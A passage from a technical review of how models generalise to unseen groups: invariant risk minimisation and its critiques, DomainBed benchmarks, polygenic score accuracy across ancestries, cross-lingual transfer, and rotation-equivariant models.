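Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits the model into a part that turns the input into features and a final part that turns the features into a prediction. It minimises total loss on the condition that the final part is the best possible one for every training group separately. Checking this exactly is slow, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a shortcut. They imagine multiplying every prediction by a number s. If a change in s away from 1 would reduce the loss in some group, the final part is not the best one for that group. Training therefore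 minimises

sum over groups of: L + λ × (rate of change of L with s, at s = 1)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the pooled formula, the rate of change is 0.59 in the first group and −0.59 in the second. These cancel in an average, which is why pooled training stops there, but their squares add up. For X₁ alone, both rates are zero.

The invariant X₁ formula has a higher training error than the pooled formula. Its losses of 10 and 20 add up to 30, compared with 1.9 for the pooled formula, so its total with the penalty included is lower only if λ is above about 41. If X₂ is just as reliable in the new group, using IRM to select the X₁ formula means giving up a very accurate formula with no benefit.

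### How many groups invariance needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, made the main theoretical criticism of IRM. They studied classification with unlimited data from each group, so the failures they found don't come from small samples. In their model, each example has invariant features, such as an animal's shape, and environmental features, such as its background, whose link to the label varies between groups.

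If everything is linear, IRM finds the right rule when there are more training groups than environmental features. With fewer groups, or the same number, a rule that uses environmental features can also satisfy IRM's condition, and it has a lower training error than the right rule.

With two environmental features, IRM can accept a classifier that relies only on the background. Suppose the backgrounds of cow pictures are, on average, 2 units greener than the midpoint and 1 unit brighter in the first group, and 1 unit greener and 2 units brighter in the second. For camels the signs are reversed, and the random variation is the same everywhere. Each feature's link to the label differs between the groups, but greenness plus brightness averages 3 for cows in both, so the best classifier based on this sum is the same in both and IRM accepts it. A third group where cow pictures are 1 unit greener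 and 1 unit brighter would rule it out, because the sum there is 2. Photographs may have thousands of environmental features, so a dataset is unlikely to have enough groups to rule out every such classifier.

The result for nonlinear models is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a model that uses only invariant features for inputs near the training groups and all features elsewhere, as pooled training would. With 100 environmental features and a suitable definition of "near", fewer than about four training examples in a million fall outside the region where the model uses only invariant features. IRM's penalty for this model is therefore tiny, and training would do little to rule it out. But nearly all examples from a sufficiently different group fall outside that region, and if the environmental features predict the wrong label there, the model gets almost everything wrong. Training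 groups that covered the whole range of environments would prevent this, but then pooled training should do about as well as IRM.

Two points partly answer this criticism of IRM. The construction proves that IRM's objective permits a bad model, but it doesn't prove that training would find that model. The linear result also guarantees that IRM succeeds with enough groups, and the example with X₁ and X₂ meets the same kind of condition with two groups and one unreliable feature. Neither point provides a guarantee for the nonlinear networks that most people use. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), which takes a causal approach to the nonlinear case, acknowledges that the main result of Arjovsky and colleagues covers only linear models and sufficiently diverse training groups.

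### Comparisons with pooled training

By 2020, dozens of papers had reported methods that beat pooled training on unseen groups, but the papers used different networks and tuning procedures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test, DomainBed, to compare nine methods on seven image datasets. They repeated the study three times, which required training 45,900 networks. The table shows average accuracy on the held-out groups for five of the methods, under three ways of choosing the settings. CORAL and MMD both push the features towards the same distribution in every training group.

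| Method | Chosen on training groups | Chosen by holding out training groups | Chosen on the test group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

No method beat pooled training by more than one point on average. Pooled training also beat the best published results on four datasets, partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network and stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and altered colours). They note that these changes might also improve other methods.

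Some differences are larger on individual datasets than in the averages. About three-quarters of group DRO's deficit in the first column comes from DomainNet, where it scored 33.7%, compared with 41.2% for pooled training. On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 70.2% and pooled training scored 58.5% when the settings were chosen on the test group, but both scored about 52% when the settings were chosen on the training groups. The artificial task in WOODS showed the same pattern.

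In a broader comparison in 2023, Yang and colleagues tested 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models. They separated four kinds of shift: a misleading attribute, a rare attribute, a rare class and an attribute missing from training. The methods improved results on some kinds of shift but not others. A gain on Waterbirds, which combines the first three kinds, is therefore little evidence that a method helps when an attribute is missing from training. Only three of the 12 datasets included that kind of shift.

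Their framework also shows why an attribute missing from training is a different problem. For each attribute, it multiplies the evidence from a picture's essential features by the attribute's frequency within a class divided by its frequency overall. If 90% of cows stand on grass but only 50% of all animals do, grass multiplies the evidence for "cow" by 1.8. A method can correct this ratio once it has examples to estimate it from, but for a background that never occurs in training, the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

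### Where the errors come from

A low score on an unseen group does not show which part of a model failed. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) separates the possible causes by measuring four error rates. Like IRM, it treats a network as a feature extractor followed by a classifier.

| Measurement | Error | Increase | What the increase measures |
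|---|---|---|---|
| The model on its training groups | 2% | 2 | Failure to fit the training data |
| Best possible classifier for the new groups, same features | 10% | 8 | Features that do not separate the new groups' classes |
| Best single classifier for old and new groups, tested on the new ones | 15% | 5 | Features that separate the classes differently in old and new groups |
| The model itself on the new groups | 40% | 25 | A poor choice of classifier |

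Most of this model's error on the new groups comes from its final classifier. A different classifier using the same features could have 15% error on those groups. This diagnosis requires labelled examples from the new groups, so it can help explain why a model failed on them but can't prevent the failure.

When Galstyan and colleagues applied this to real models, the largest source of error varied with the method, the dataset, the strength of the penalty and the length of training. They found two common problems with methods that try to make features look alike across groups. On Colored MNIST, most methods achieved this only for the training groups. On tumour slides, the features became more alike across all hospitals but less useful for recognising tumours at the unseen hospital.

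Matching features perfectly across groups does not help if the labels are reversed between them, as in the case where the divergence is 0 but λ is 1. Galstyan and colleagues kept the features fixed and changed only the classifier, which improved results considerably even with very basic methods. They suggest that learning rich features and then choosing the classifier carefully may be more promising than forcing features to match.

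### Tests on language models

DomainBed's networks were small by current standards, so its findings may not apply to newer pretrained models. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) provide a narrow check on language models in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*. They trained only a linear classifier, not the whole model, to recognise toxic statements about different groups of people from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The classifier's weights form a "concept direction" for toxicity.

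The statements came from the ToxiGen dataset. In training, 65% were about LGBTQ people and 5% were about each of seven other groups. Each of the seven test mixtures was dominated by a different one of those seven groups. The table shows average accuracy. V-REx is an invariance method that penalises differences in loss between groups, and CARE is the new method.

| Model | Pooled training | IRM | V-REx | Group DRO | CARE, shared direction |
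|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 9 | 61.0% | 55.2% | 58.5% | 55.8% | 61.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 61.1% | 55.1% | 57.7% | 56.4% | 68.4% |
| Ministral-3B, layer 10 | 72.6% | 74.6% | 75.6% | 75.1% | 79.0% |

The three older methods did worse than pooled training on GPT-2 but two to three points better on Ministral-3B, a newer model. As in DomainBed, none of them reliably improved on pooled training, but the gains on Ministral-3B leave open whether this holds for larger pretrained networks.

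CARE accounts for the possibility that a model may represent toxicity somewhat differently for each group. It learns one direction shared by all groups, plus a correction for each group at right angles to it. During training, the classifier uses both the shared direction and a group's correction to classify statements about that group. Each correction can capture what is specific to its group, so the shared direction may capture what the groups have in common. A group absent from training has no correction, so the classifier can use only the shared direction.

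Karlekar and colleagues tested this on statements about five groups that they had left out of training and tuning: Jewish, Latino, Muslim and Native American people, and people with mental disabilities. CARE's shared direction was the most accurate method in 11 of the 15 combinations of group and setting in the table, and had the highest average in each of the three settings. This is encouraging because the methods it beat included IRM, V-REx and group DRO, all trained with the same group labels.

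However, the 15 cases are not independent, because they reuse five groups and two models. Some of the omitted groups are similar to groups in the training data, which included statements about Mexican people, Middle Eastern people and people with physical disabilities. The classifiers also used activations from language models whose pretraining probably included a good deal of text about all five groups.

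## Accuracy against distance: genetic scores and languages

Some researchers keep the training data and method fixed and measure how a model's accuracy changes with distance from the population or language that supplied most of its training data, much as was done with similarity bins for drug molecules. Geneticists have done this with scores that predict height or disease risk, and language researchers with models that learn a task in one language and perform it in another.

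### How a polygenic score works

People's DNA differs at millions of positions. Many of these differences are changes to a single letter, known as SNPs (single nucleotide polymorphisms), and a person carries zero, one or two copies of the less common version of each. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) goes through the SNPs in a large sample of people and estimates how much a trait changes with each extra copy. A polygenic score adds up these estimates for one person. Saunders, Vrieze and Liu (2026), in *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use*, use the standard formula, which for M SNPs is

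score = β₁G₁ + β₂G₂ + … + β_M G_M

Each G is the number of copies the person carries, and each β is the estimated effect of one copy. If three SNPs have estimated effects on height of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 centimetres, a person with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 centimetres. Real scores can use millions of SNPs.

The usual measure of accuracy is R², here the share of a trait's variation that the score accounts for. Relative accuracy is the R² in one population divided by the R² in people of European ancestry. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (Alemu, Young and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that people of other ancestries make up less than 14% of GWAS participants.

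### Why a marker can stop working

The SNPs that a GWAS picks out usually do not affect the trait themselves. Neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to pass from parent to child together, so particular versions of nearby SNPs often occur in the same people. Geneticists call this correlation linkage disequilibrium. A score can include a SNP because it usually accompanies a causal variant, as grass accompanied the cows in the photographs.

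Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*. Suppose the squared correlation between a SNP and a causal variant is 0.8 in the GWAS population and 0.6 in another. The SNP then explains 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 25% less of the variation in the second population, even though the causal variant has the same effect there.

These correlations depend on a population's history. *Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction* (Oselu, Isewon and colleagues, 2026) explains that modern humans originated in Africa and that migration out of the continent reduced the genetic diversity of the populations that left. Linkage disequilibrium generally extends over shorter stretches of DNA in African populations, so a marker chosen in Europeans may be too far from the causal variant to track it in people of African ancestry.

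The second factor is allele frequency, which is how common each version of a SNP is. If the less common version has frequency p, the SNP contributes 2p(1 − p)β² to the variation in a trait. That is 0.5β² when p is 0.5 but only 0.095β² when p is 0.05, so a SNP with the same effect in two populations can contribute about a fifth as much variation in one as in the other. A GWAS most easily detects variants that are common in its sample, so European scores disproportionately include variants that tend to be less common elsewhere.

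A score can also leave out a variant that matters a lot in another population. One SNP strongly affects the number of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, in people of African ancestry. It is rare in British people, so a score trained on them didn't include it. In tests in Los Angeles, people genetically farther from the British sample had slightly lower neutrophil counts on average but slightly higher scores, partly because the score left out this SNP.

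To test whether these two factors alone could reduce accuracy, Wang, Guo and colleagues combined real DNA data with invented traits in which every causal variant had the same effect in all populations. Scores built on Europeans still had a relative accuracy of about 91% in South Asian, 77% in East Asian and 46% in African ancestries. As in the simulated RNA data, the underlying rule was the same everywhere, but the model had learned a version that worked best in the dominant group.

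### How much of the loss these factors explain

Real traits may also have different causal effects in different populations. The 2020 study derived a formula that separates the possible causes:

relative accuracy ≈ ρ² × (h₂²/h₁²) × F

Here ρ is the correlation between the causal effects in the two populations. The two h² terms are the trait's heritabilities, the share of its variation in each population due to genetic differences. F combines linkage disequilibrium and allele frequencies, which researchers can estimate from reference collections of DNA. Since most causal variants are unknown, the method uses nearby SNPs closely correlated with a marker as candidate causal variants. If ρ and the ratio of heritabilities are both 1, F is the relative accuracy expected from linkage disequilibrium and allele frequencies alone.

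Alemu and colleagues applied this method to 52 health-related, behavioural and social traits.

| Ancestry | Observed relative accuracy | Expected from the two factors | Share of the loss explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 24% | 36% | 82% |
| East Asian | 37% | 79% | 34% |
| South Asian | 51% | 87% | 25% |

For African ancestries, the formula predicts a loss of 64 points and the observed loss is 76, so the formula explains 84% of the loss. The table gives 82% because Alemu and colleagues averaged the shares for individual traits, leaving out traits with no clear loss.

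Most of the loss in African ancestries is therefore roughly what we would expect if causal variants had the same effects in everyone. This agrees with *Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes* (Hu, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), which found that effects are largely similar across human groups. In the two Asian groups, though, most of the loss remains unexplained.

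These percentages cannot be read as exact fractions of the loss. For LDL cholesterol in African ancestries, the percentage was well over 100% because the score was more accurate than the formula predicted. Another factor may have offset part of the expected loss, or the formula may have overestimated it.

The low share for East Asian ancestries is also uncertain, and less well supported than the high share for African ancestries. Saunders and colleagues used the same formula on five smoking and drinking traits and found that the two factors explained 84% of the loss in African ancestries and 67% in East Asian ancestries. Their East Asian figure comes from only two traits, and they built their scores differently, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

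Saunders and colleagues also tested the role of linkage disequilibrium by comparing SNPs with different recombination rates. Recombination, the exchange of DNA between paired chromosomes, breaks up correlations between SNPs. Where it is rare, those correlations are more alike across populations, so scores should transfer better. They did, but even for the quarter of SNPs with the least recombination, relative accuracy was only 2.7% in African ancestries and 26% in East Asian ones. Differences in linkage disequilibrium therefore cannot account for all of the loss in accuracy.

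Accuracy also depends on the type of trait. In African ancestries, Alemu and colleagues found an average relative accuracy of 36% for blood measurements and 12% for cognition and education. Behaviour may depend more on surroundings, and an ordinary GWAS can mix the effects of surroundings into its estimates. For example, if people with a certain SNP tend to grow up in richer areas, the SNP may appear to affect their education.

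A family-based GWAS reduces this problem by using the random way parents pass on their DNA. For body mass index in African ancestries, switching to family-based estimates raised relative accuracy from 5% to 34%. That was the only clear improvement after Alemu and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The family studies were much smaller, though, so they could easily have missed others.

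### Distance along a continuum

Broad ancestry groups have no sharp boundaries. In *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023) found that about 6% of the people in a Los Angeles medical database fitted none of the standard groups they used. They therefore measured each person's genetic distance from the centre of the training data instead, using the 20 main directions of genetic variation in that data.

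Ding and colleagues took genetic scores built from data on 371,018 white British people and applied them to 36,778 people in Los Angeles. Across 84 traits, the correlation between accuracy and genetic distance from the British group averaged −0.95. Even among people of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower in the furthest tenth than in the closest tenth. The scores were about as accurate for that furthest tenth as for the closest tenth of Hispanic and Latino people.

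However, this accuracy is a calculated value. Ding and colleagues defined a person's genetic value as the sum of the true effects of that person's variants, and calculated how accurately a score should estimate it:

accuracy = 1 − (remaining uncertainty about the genetic value / total variance of the genetic value)

The calculation assumes that each variant has the same effect in everyone. In its simplest form, the result depends on a quantity that is almost perfectly correlated with genetic distance, so the method itself largely guarantees a strong correlation between estimated accuracy and distance. Ding and colleagues call their measure an upper bound on true accuracy.

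They also compared the scores with people's measured heights. When they grouped people by distance, the correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.92, so average accuracy did fall with distance. Saunders and colleagues found a similar correlation of −0.96 for a European score that predicts whether someone has ever smoked regularly. For a score built on people of African ancestry, the correlation between accuracy and distance from that group was only −0.33. The African GWAS was about 22 times smaller, so its score may already have been too inaccurate for a decline to show clearly.

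### Why distance says little about one person

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, built scores from 336,923 white British people, tested them on 69,500 others in the same database, and measured the error in each person's prediction. For height, genetic distance accounted for only 0.51% of the variation in squared error between people.

The Townsend Deprivation Index, a measure of local poverty, explained about as much of the variation as genetic distance did, and more for most of the 15 traits. It accounted for 0.02% to 0.53% of the variation, depending on the trait. Average errors rose steadily with deprivation for 11 of the 15 traits.

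In the same data, genetic distance can correlate strongly with a score's average accuracy but only weakly with its error for individuals. Suppose a trait has variance 1, and the score's R² falls evenly from 20% for the people genetically closest to the training population to 5% for the most distant. The expected squared error then rises from 0.80 to 0.95. But one person's squared error can be far above or below that, because the score leaves out most of what affects the trait.

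If the errors follow a bell curve, the variance of squared error at a given distance is about 1.5. If people are spread evenly over the distances, the variance in expected squared error due to distance is 0.15²/12, or about 0.002. Distance therefore accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in individual squared error, even though R² falls by three-quarters. Averaging over n people divides the 1.5 by n but does not reduce the effect of distance.

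| People in each average | Correlation between distance and average squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 278 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 |

The middle row uses the group size in the 2026 study, and Saunders and colleagues' groups for smoking had slightly more than 10,000 people. Ding and colleagues calculated each person's expected accuracy, which has none of this random variation, so they could find a strong correlation without averaging over people.

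A figure of 0.51% therefore means that distance is nearly useless for judging whether a particular person's prediction is right, but distance can still have more than a little effect on average accuracy. If the errors follow a bell curve, 0.51% corresponds to an expected squared error that typically varies with distance by about 10% around its mean.

The comparison with poverty is still informative, because random variation limits both measures equally. A study that recorded only genetic distance would have missed a factor of similar size. But distance might account for more in a more evenly spread sample. More than half of the people tested had a distance below 10, on a scale where people from Beijing average about 100 and Yoruba people from Nigeria about 190.

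### Different traits and different measures

Wang, Lin and colleagues found that accuracy for height declined almost steadily with distance from the training sample, but predictions of weight and body fat were best at intermediate distances. For several white blood cell traits, R² fell almost to zero at a short distance.

Wang, Lin and colleagues looked for a cause by re-estimating the effects of the same SNPs in people fairly close to the training sample. For lymphocyte count, a measure of another type of white blood cell, 31.7% of the SNPs now appeared to act in the opposite direction, compared with 9.6% for triglycerides, a blood fat with similar heritability. Chance would reverse some estimates for both traits, since the second sample was much smaller. The researchers suggest that immune genes have evolved quickly in response to local conditions. If so, part of the relation between DNA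 and the trait has changed, and better markers alone would not restore the score's accuracy.

Whether accuracy falls or rises with distance can depend on how it is measured. For white blood cell count, R² was near zero far from the training sample, yet squared errors became smaller. This can happen if the trait varies less among distant people. With a trait variance of 1 and an R² of 10%, the average squared error is 0.9. With a variance of 0.7 and an R² of zero, it is 0.7, even though the score no longer predicts the trait.

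For type 2 diabetes, Wang, Lin and colleagues predicted the disease in anyone whose score was above a fixed cut-off. Precision, the share of these predictions that were correct, stayed about the same at medium and large distances. Recall, the share of actual cases that were predicted, rose at large distances. Recall can rise simply because more people score above the cut-off. Ding and colleagues found that scores shifted with distance for 82 of their 84 traits, and for 30 traits the score shifted in the opposite direction to the trait. A fixed cut-off can therefore select very different shares of people in different populations.

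### From one language to another

Languages pose a similar problem because most have few labelled examples. In zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, researchers take a model pretrained on text in many languages, train it further on labelled examples in one language (the source), and test it on another (the target) without giving it any labelled examples in that language. For instance, a model might learn to find people's names in English news and then look for names in Swahili. Pretraining often includes unlabelled text in the target language, so the language is not entirely new to the model, just as many RNA families were not new to RiNALMo.

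A common claim is that models transfer better between more closely related languages. In *Cross-Linguistic Transfer in Multilingual NLP*, Bankula and Bankula (2025) tested the XLM-R model on a small set of languages. Scores often exceeded 0.70 within a language family but sometimes fell below 0.50 between families, and they declined as the distance between languages grew.

This is weak evidence. The paper describes the task as labelling parts of speech, but its dataset marks names of people and places. Chinese had some of the lowest scores, but the model scored only 0.12 on Chinese even after training on it, so distance cannot be the main reason for the low scores.

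Ebrahimi, Wiemerslage and von der Wense (2025), in *Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer*, measured closeness inside the model instead. Their method requires only unlabelled text in the target language:

1. Run the text through a multilingual model and record the numbers that represent each word or piece of a word.
2. Find the five most similar pieces in text from the possible source languages.
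3. Count how often each source language appears among these matches, and rank the languages by that count.

The closest matches for the French word "probablement" included Italian, English, Slovenian, Catalan and Portuguese words. In the largest test of labelling parts of speech, the five highest-ranked sources gave an average accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 58.7% for the top five from an older method based on vocabulary, grammar and language families. The advantage was much smaller for finding names, with F1 scores of 59.6 and 57.1.

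Relatedness may still matter, since it can affect how a model represents two languages. But a model can represent a closely related language badly if it had little text to learn from. Ebrahimi and colleagues also note that earlier studies disagree about whether shared vocabulary predicts transfer.

### African languages without pretraining

Pretraining makes it hard to know what a model has already learned about a language. *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (Vangala, Peddi and colleagues, September 2026) avoided this problem by using simple models with no pretraining. The models counted sequences of two to five characters and learned which sequences pointed to each answer. They classified news by topic in 16 languages and tweets by sentiment in 12. Most of the languages were African, and the news set also included English and French.

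Vangala and colleagues trained a model on each language and tested it on every other. They measured how much of the gap it closed between a trivial guess and a model trained on the target language:

recovery = (transferred model − most common label) / (target language's own model − most common label)

If always guessing the most common label scores 0.10, the target language's own model scores 0.80 and the transferred model scores 0.19, recovery is 0.09/0.70, or about 13%. Median recovery was about 13% for news and 4% for sentiment.

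The best transfers had particular explanations.

| Training language → test language | Task | Recovery | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → Nigerian Pidgin | News | 92% | Shared vocabulary |
| Igbo → Nigerian Pidgin | News | 79% | The same names in Nigerian news |
| Rundi → Lingala | News | 69% | Shared loanwords and place names |
| Tigrinya → Amharic | News | 68% | Shared script |
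| Xitsonga → Amharic | Sentiment | 74% | Similar mix of labels |
| Moroccan → Algerian Arabic | Sentiment | 72% | Shared script and vocabulary |

The Xitsonga result is misleading because the transferred model labelled most Amharic tweets negative, and 67% of the test tweets were negative. The model could therefore score well without learning much about sentiment in Amharic.

Vangala and colleagues conclude that shared script and vocabulary matter more than language family. Hausa, for example, transferred poorly to Somali and Oromo, which belong to a different branch of the same broad family. But the study can't fully separate these influences, because Amharic and Tigrinya share a script but are also closely related, and Rundi and Lingala are both Bantu languages. The topic labels also differed between languages, so a model could lose points by predicting a topic that wasn't among the test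 language's labels.

A few labels in the target language helped a great deal when the researchers combined them with data from all the other languages. With 25 labelled news articles, adding the other languages raised the average F1 score by 0.20. The benefit almost disappeared at 800 articles, and with all the available data, pooling reduced accuracy in 9 of the 16 languages. The pooled model has to give a character sequence the same meaning in every language, so data from other languages can override what it would have learned from the target language alone.

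Pretraining can greatly reduce the number of labels a model needs in each language. The simple models needed about 400 labelled articles to reach 90% of their full accuracy in a typical language. Vangala and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a large pretrained model reached about 93% of full accuracy with ten examples per topic, or 40 to 70 articles in all. The low recovery figures therefore measure what models can transfer from spelling alone, not the limits of current language models.

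### Luxembourgish and current models

*Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Philippy, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that transfer to Luxembourgish falls short of expectations, even though the language seems like an easy case. Luxembourgish is closely related to German, has many words from French and uses the Latin alphabet. It also has more Wikipedia articles than Yoruba or Igbo, despite having only about 400,000 speakers, while each of those languages has at least 50 times as many speakers.

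Poor data are part of the problem. Philippy and colleagues checked four collections that pair English sentences with supposed Luxembourgish translations. In one, 0.8% of the "Luxembourgish" text was in another language. In the other three, the share was 21%, 70% and 99%. Counting sentences would therefore have overstated how much Luxembourgish the collections contained.

The training task also mattered. A common way to classify topics without labelled examples is to train a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For Luxembourgish, earlier work by some of the same researchers found that this worked less well than training on a dictionary's synonyms, translations and example sentences, even when the sentence pairs were in Luxembourgish. They suggest that judging sentence pairs was harder and required a better grasp of the language than the model had.

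Philippy and colleagues report that multilingual models can often perform well on tasks in languages with few or no labelled examples. Their work on instructions also suggests that models can understand Luxembourgish better than they write it. A model did better when given examples with instructions in English, French or German and answers in Luxembourgish than when given examples entirely in Luxembourgish.

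The gap still has not closed, however. Philippy and colleagues observe that large commercial models remain noticeably less fluent in Luxembourgish than in neighbouring languages, and often confuse it with German. So a closely related dominant language can help a model but also cause errors. Philippy and colleagues give no scores for this comparison, so we can't tell from it how much the newest models have improved.

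### What observation cannot separate

Distance from the training data usually comes with other differences. Populations genetically distant from the training sample may also have different access to healthcare, and their doctors may diagnose or record a disease differently. Oselu and colleagues list these differences, along with how a study recruits and tests people, among the reasons a score's accuracy can change between settings. Similarly, languages unlike English often have less text and less reliable labels.

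Poor measurement can look like a failure to transfer. Suppose a score accounts for 0.2 units of variance in a trait whose total variance is 1, so R² is 20%. If a clinic's measurements add random noise with variance 0.5, R² falls by a third, to 0.2/1.5, or 13%. If clinics serving distant populations had noisier records, the score's apparent accuracy would decline with distance even if it worked equally well for everyone.

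Some comparisons can narrow down the causes. The 2020 simulations kept causal effects and measurement the same, so they show that differences in linkage disequilibrium and allele frequency are enough to reduce accuracy, but not how much of the loss in a real clinic these differences cause. Wang, Lin and colleagues compared accuracy at different levels of deprivation, but deprivation may reflect differences in health, diet or medical care.

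The possible causes need different remedies. Studying the DNA of more people from a missing population would help if the markers are failing, but it would not correct inconsistent diagnoses. More web text would help a poorly covered language only if the text is really in that language. A graph of accuracy against distance can show where predictions get worse, but choosing a remedy requires a study that changes one possible cause and keeps the others fixed.

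## Built-in symmetry: when it transfers and when it misleads

Researchers test built-in structure by changing a model's design while keeping the training data fixed. Symmetry is the clearest case. If a known transformation, such as a rotation, links an omitted group to the training data, a model with that symmetry built in can have a mathematical guarantee for the omitted group. The guarantee fails if the real problem lacks the symmetry.

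### Equivariance and invariance

Consider a model that predicts the force on each atom in a molecule from the atoms' positions. If the molecule rotates, the true forces rotate with it. The model f is equivariant if its predictions always do the same:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is the input, g is a rotation and g·x is the rotated input. Suppose the model predicts a force of (0, 2) on an atom at (1, 0). If the whole molecule makes a quarter turn anticlockwise, the atom moves to (0, 1), and an equivariant model must predict a force of (−2, 0).

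A molecule's energy does not change when the molecule rotates, so a model f of that energy should be invariant to rotation, meaning that f(g·x) = f(x) for any molecule x and rotation g. The same definition applies to other transformations, such as shifts and reflections.

A designer can build in invariance by giving the model only the distances between atoms, which rotation leaves unchanged. For equivariance, the designer can let the model combine whole arrows. If v and w are arrows from one atom to two of its neighbours, the output might be av + bw, where a and b depend only on distances. When v and w rotate, the output rotates with them, whatever the values of a and b, so training can adjust the model's parameters without breaking the symmetry.

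### Why the error is the same at every orientation

Let y(x) be the true answer for input x. Assume that the model is equivariant and that the world has the same symmetry, so y(g·x) = g·y(x). The size of the error on a rotated input is then

|f(g·x) − y(g·x)| = |g·f(x) − g·y(x)| = |g·(f(x) − y(x))| = |f(x) − y(x)|

The first step uses the two assumptions. The last step holds because rotating an arrow does not change its length. So the error on a rotated input equals the error on the original.

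All the rotated versions of an input form its orbit. If a model has rotation symmetry built in, training it on one orientation also determines its predictions for the rest of the orbit, including orientations absent from the training data. An unconstrained model can do well on the training orientations and still make arbitrarily large errors on others.

Judging whether the world has a given symmetry takes care. Falling objects seem to break rotational symmetry because they always fall down. In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (2024), Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues restored the symmetry by making the direction of gravity an input and rotating it along with the scene.

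### Training on a slice of orientations

*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026), a small single-author study, tested whether equivariant models, which have symmetry built in, generalise to unseen orientations. The models predicted the result of an action, such as a robot pushing a block across a table. Wang trained them on a limited range of orientations, such as 90°, then tested them on data rotated to other angles. The unconstrained models used for comparison had 4.5 to 7.4 times as many parameters as the equivariant ones and were not trained on rotated copies of the data.

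| Test | Error of equivariant model, relative to familiar orientations | Error of unconstrained model, relative to familiar orientations |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated pushing, 2D | 1.00 | 12.7 |
| Simulated clouds of points, 3D | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| Recorded robot-arm movements, 3D | 1.00 | 11.4 |

The figures are medians over five training runs. The first two rows show results for the worst unfamiliar orientation, and the last row shows an average over random rotations.

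As Wang points out, the 1.00 results follow from the proof, so they mainly confirm that the code is correct. The main finding is that the unconstrained models failed. However, in the 2D pushing run reported in detail, the unconstrained model was already worse on familiar orientations than a forecast of no change. A version that received the exact positions instead of learning its own representation is a fairer test. Its error was low on familiar orientations but rose about 16-fold on unseen ones.

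An equivariant model is guaranteed to have the same error at every orientation, but that error can be large, as it would be for an untrained model. In one 3D experiment, the equivariant model's error was about 0.43 at every orientation, on Wang's scale, where a perfect forecast has an error of 0 and a forecast of no change has an error of 1. The model had no general advantage on familiar orientations, where the larger unconstrained models sometimes did at least as well.

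A system is guaranteed to respect a symmetry only if every part of it does. Wang used the models to control simulated pushing, with a planner that tried out possible actions. When the planner's limits on actions were the same in every direction, rotating a task did not change the equivariant model's result but increased the unconstrained model's final angle error by an average of 3.7°. When the limits formed a square, which allows longer pushes along the diagonals, rotation changed the equivariant model's results on individual tasks by as much as 34°, although these changes roughly averaged out.

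Vadgama, Islam and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in a larger study, *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks*. They trained models to label the parts of 3D objects, such as the legs of a chair, with all the training objects in a standard orientation. The score measures the overlap between predicted and true parts, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Model | Standard orientation | Random rotations |
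|---|---|---|
| Equivariant to rotations and shifts | 84.3 | 84.2 |
| Same design, with coordinates added as plain numbers | 85.3 | 36.7 |
| Equivariant to shifts only | 85.2 | 31.6 |
| Equivariant to shifts only, with more capacity | 85.4 | 32.8 |

Extra capacity did not help with rotated objects. The second row shows how easily a designer can lose the guarantee. The layers were still equivariant, but the added coordinates did not rotate as arrows should, so the whole model was no longer equivariant.

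The equivariant model did slightly worse on objects in the standard orientation, where up and down are useful clues. Vadgama and colleagues recovered the difference by supplying each object's orientation as an extra input that rotates with the object. The model then scored 85.4 on both tests, but this method requires knowing each new object's orientation.

Both models were also trained to predict human movement from only 200 examples. The equivariant model's error was 5.4 with or without rotation, while the error of the model with only shift symmetry rose from 5.6 to 52.7 with rotation.

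### When the symmetry is wrong

A handwritten 8 is still an 8 when it is upside down, but a 6 becomes a 9. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, use such examples to distinguish three relations between a model's symmetry and the real problem:

- **Correct:** the transformed input also occurs in the data, and its true answer changes as the model assumes. Turning an 8 upside down is an example.
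- **Incorrect:** the transformed input occurs, but its true answer does not match the assumption, as with a 6 and a 9.
- **Extrinsic:** the transformed input never occurs in the data. An upside-down 4 is an example if all the digits are upright.

One model can have all three relations for different inputs. Incorrect symmetry puts a floor under its error. An invariant classifier has to give the same label to everything in an orbit, so its best choice is the orbit's most common label, and it gets the rest wrong. Therefore

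error ≥ sum over orbits of (share of data in the orbit − share with the orbit's most common label)

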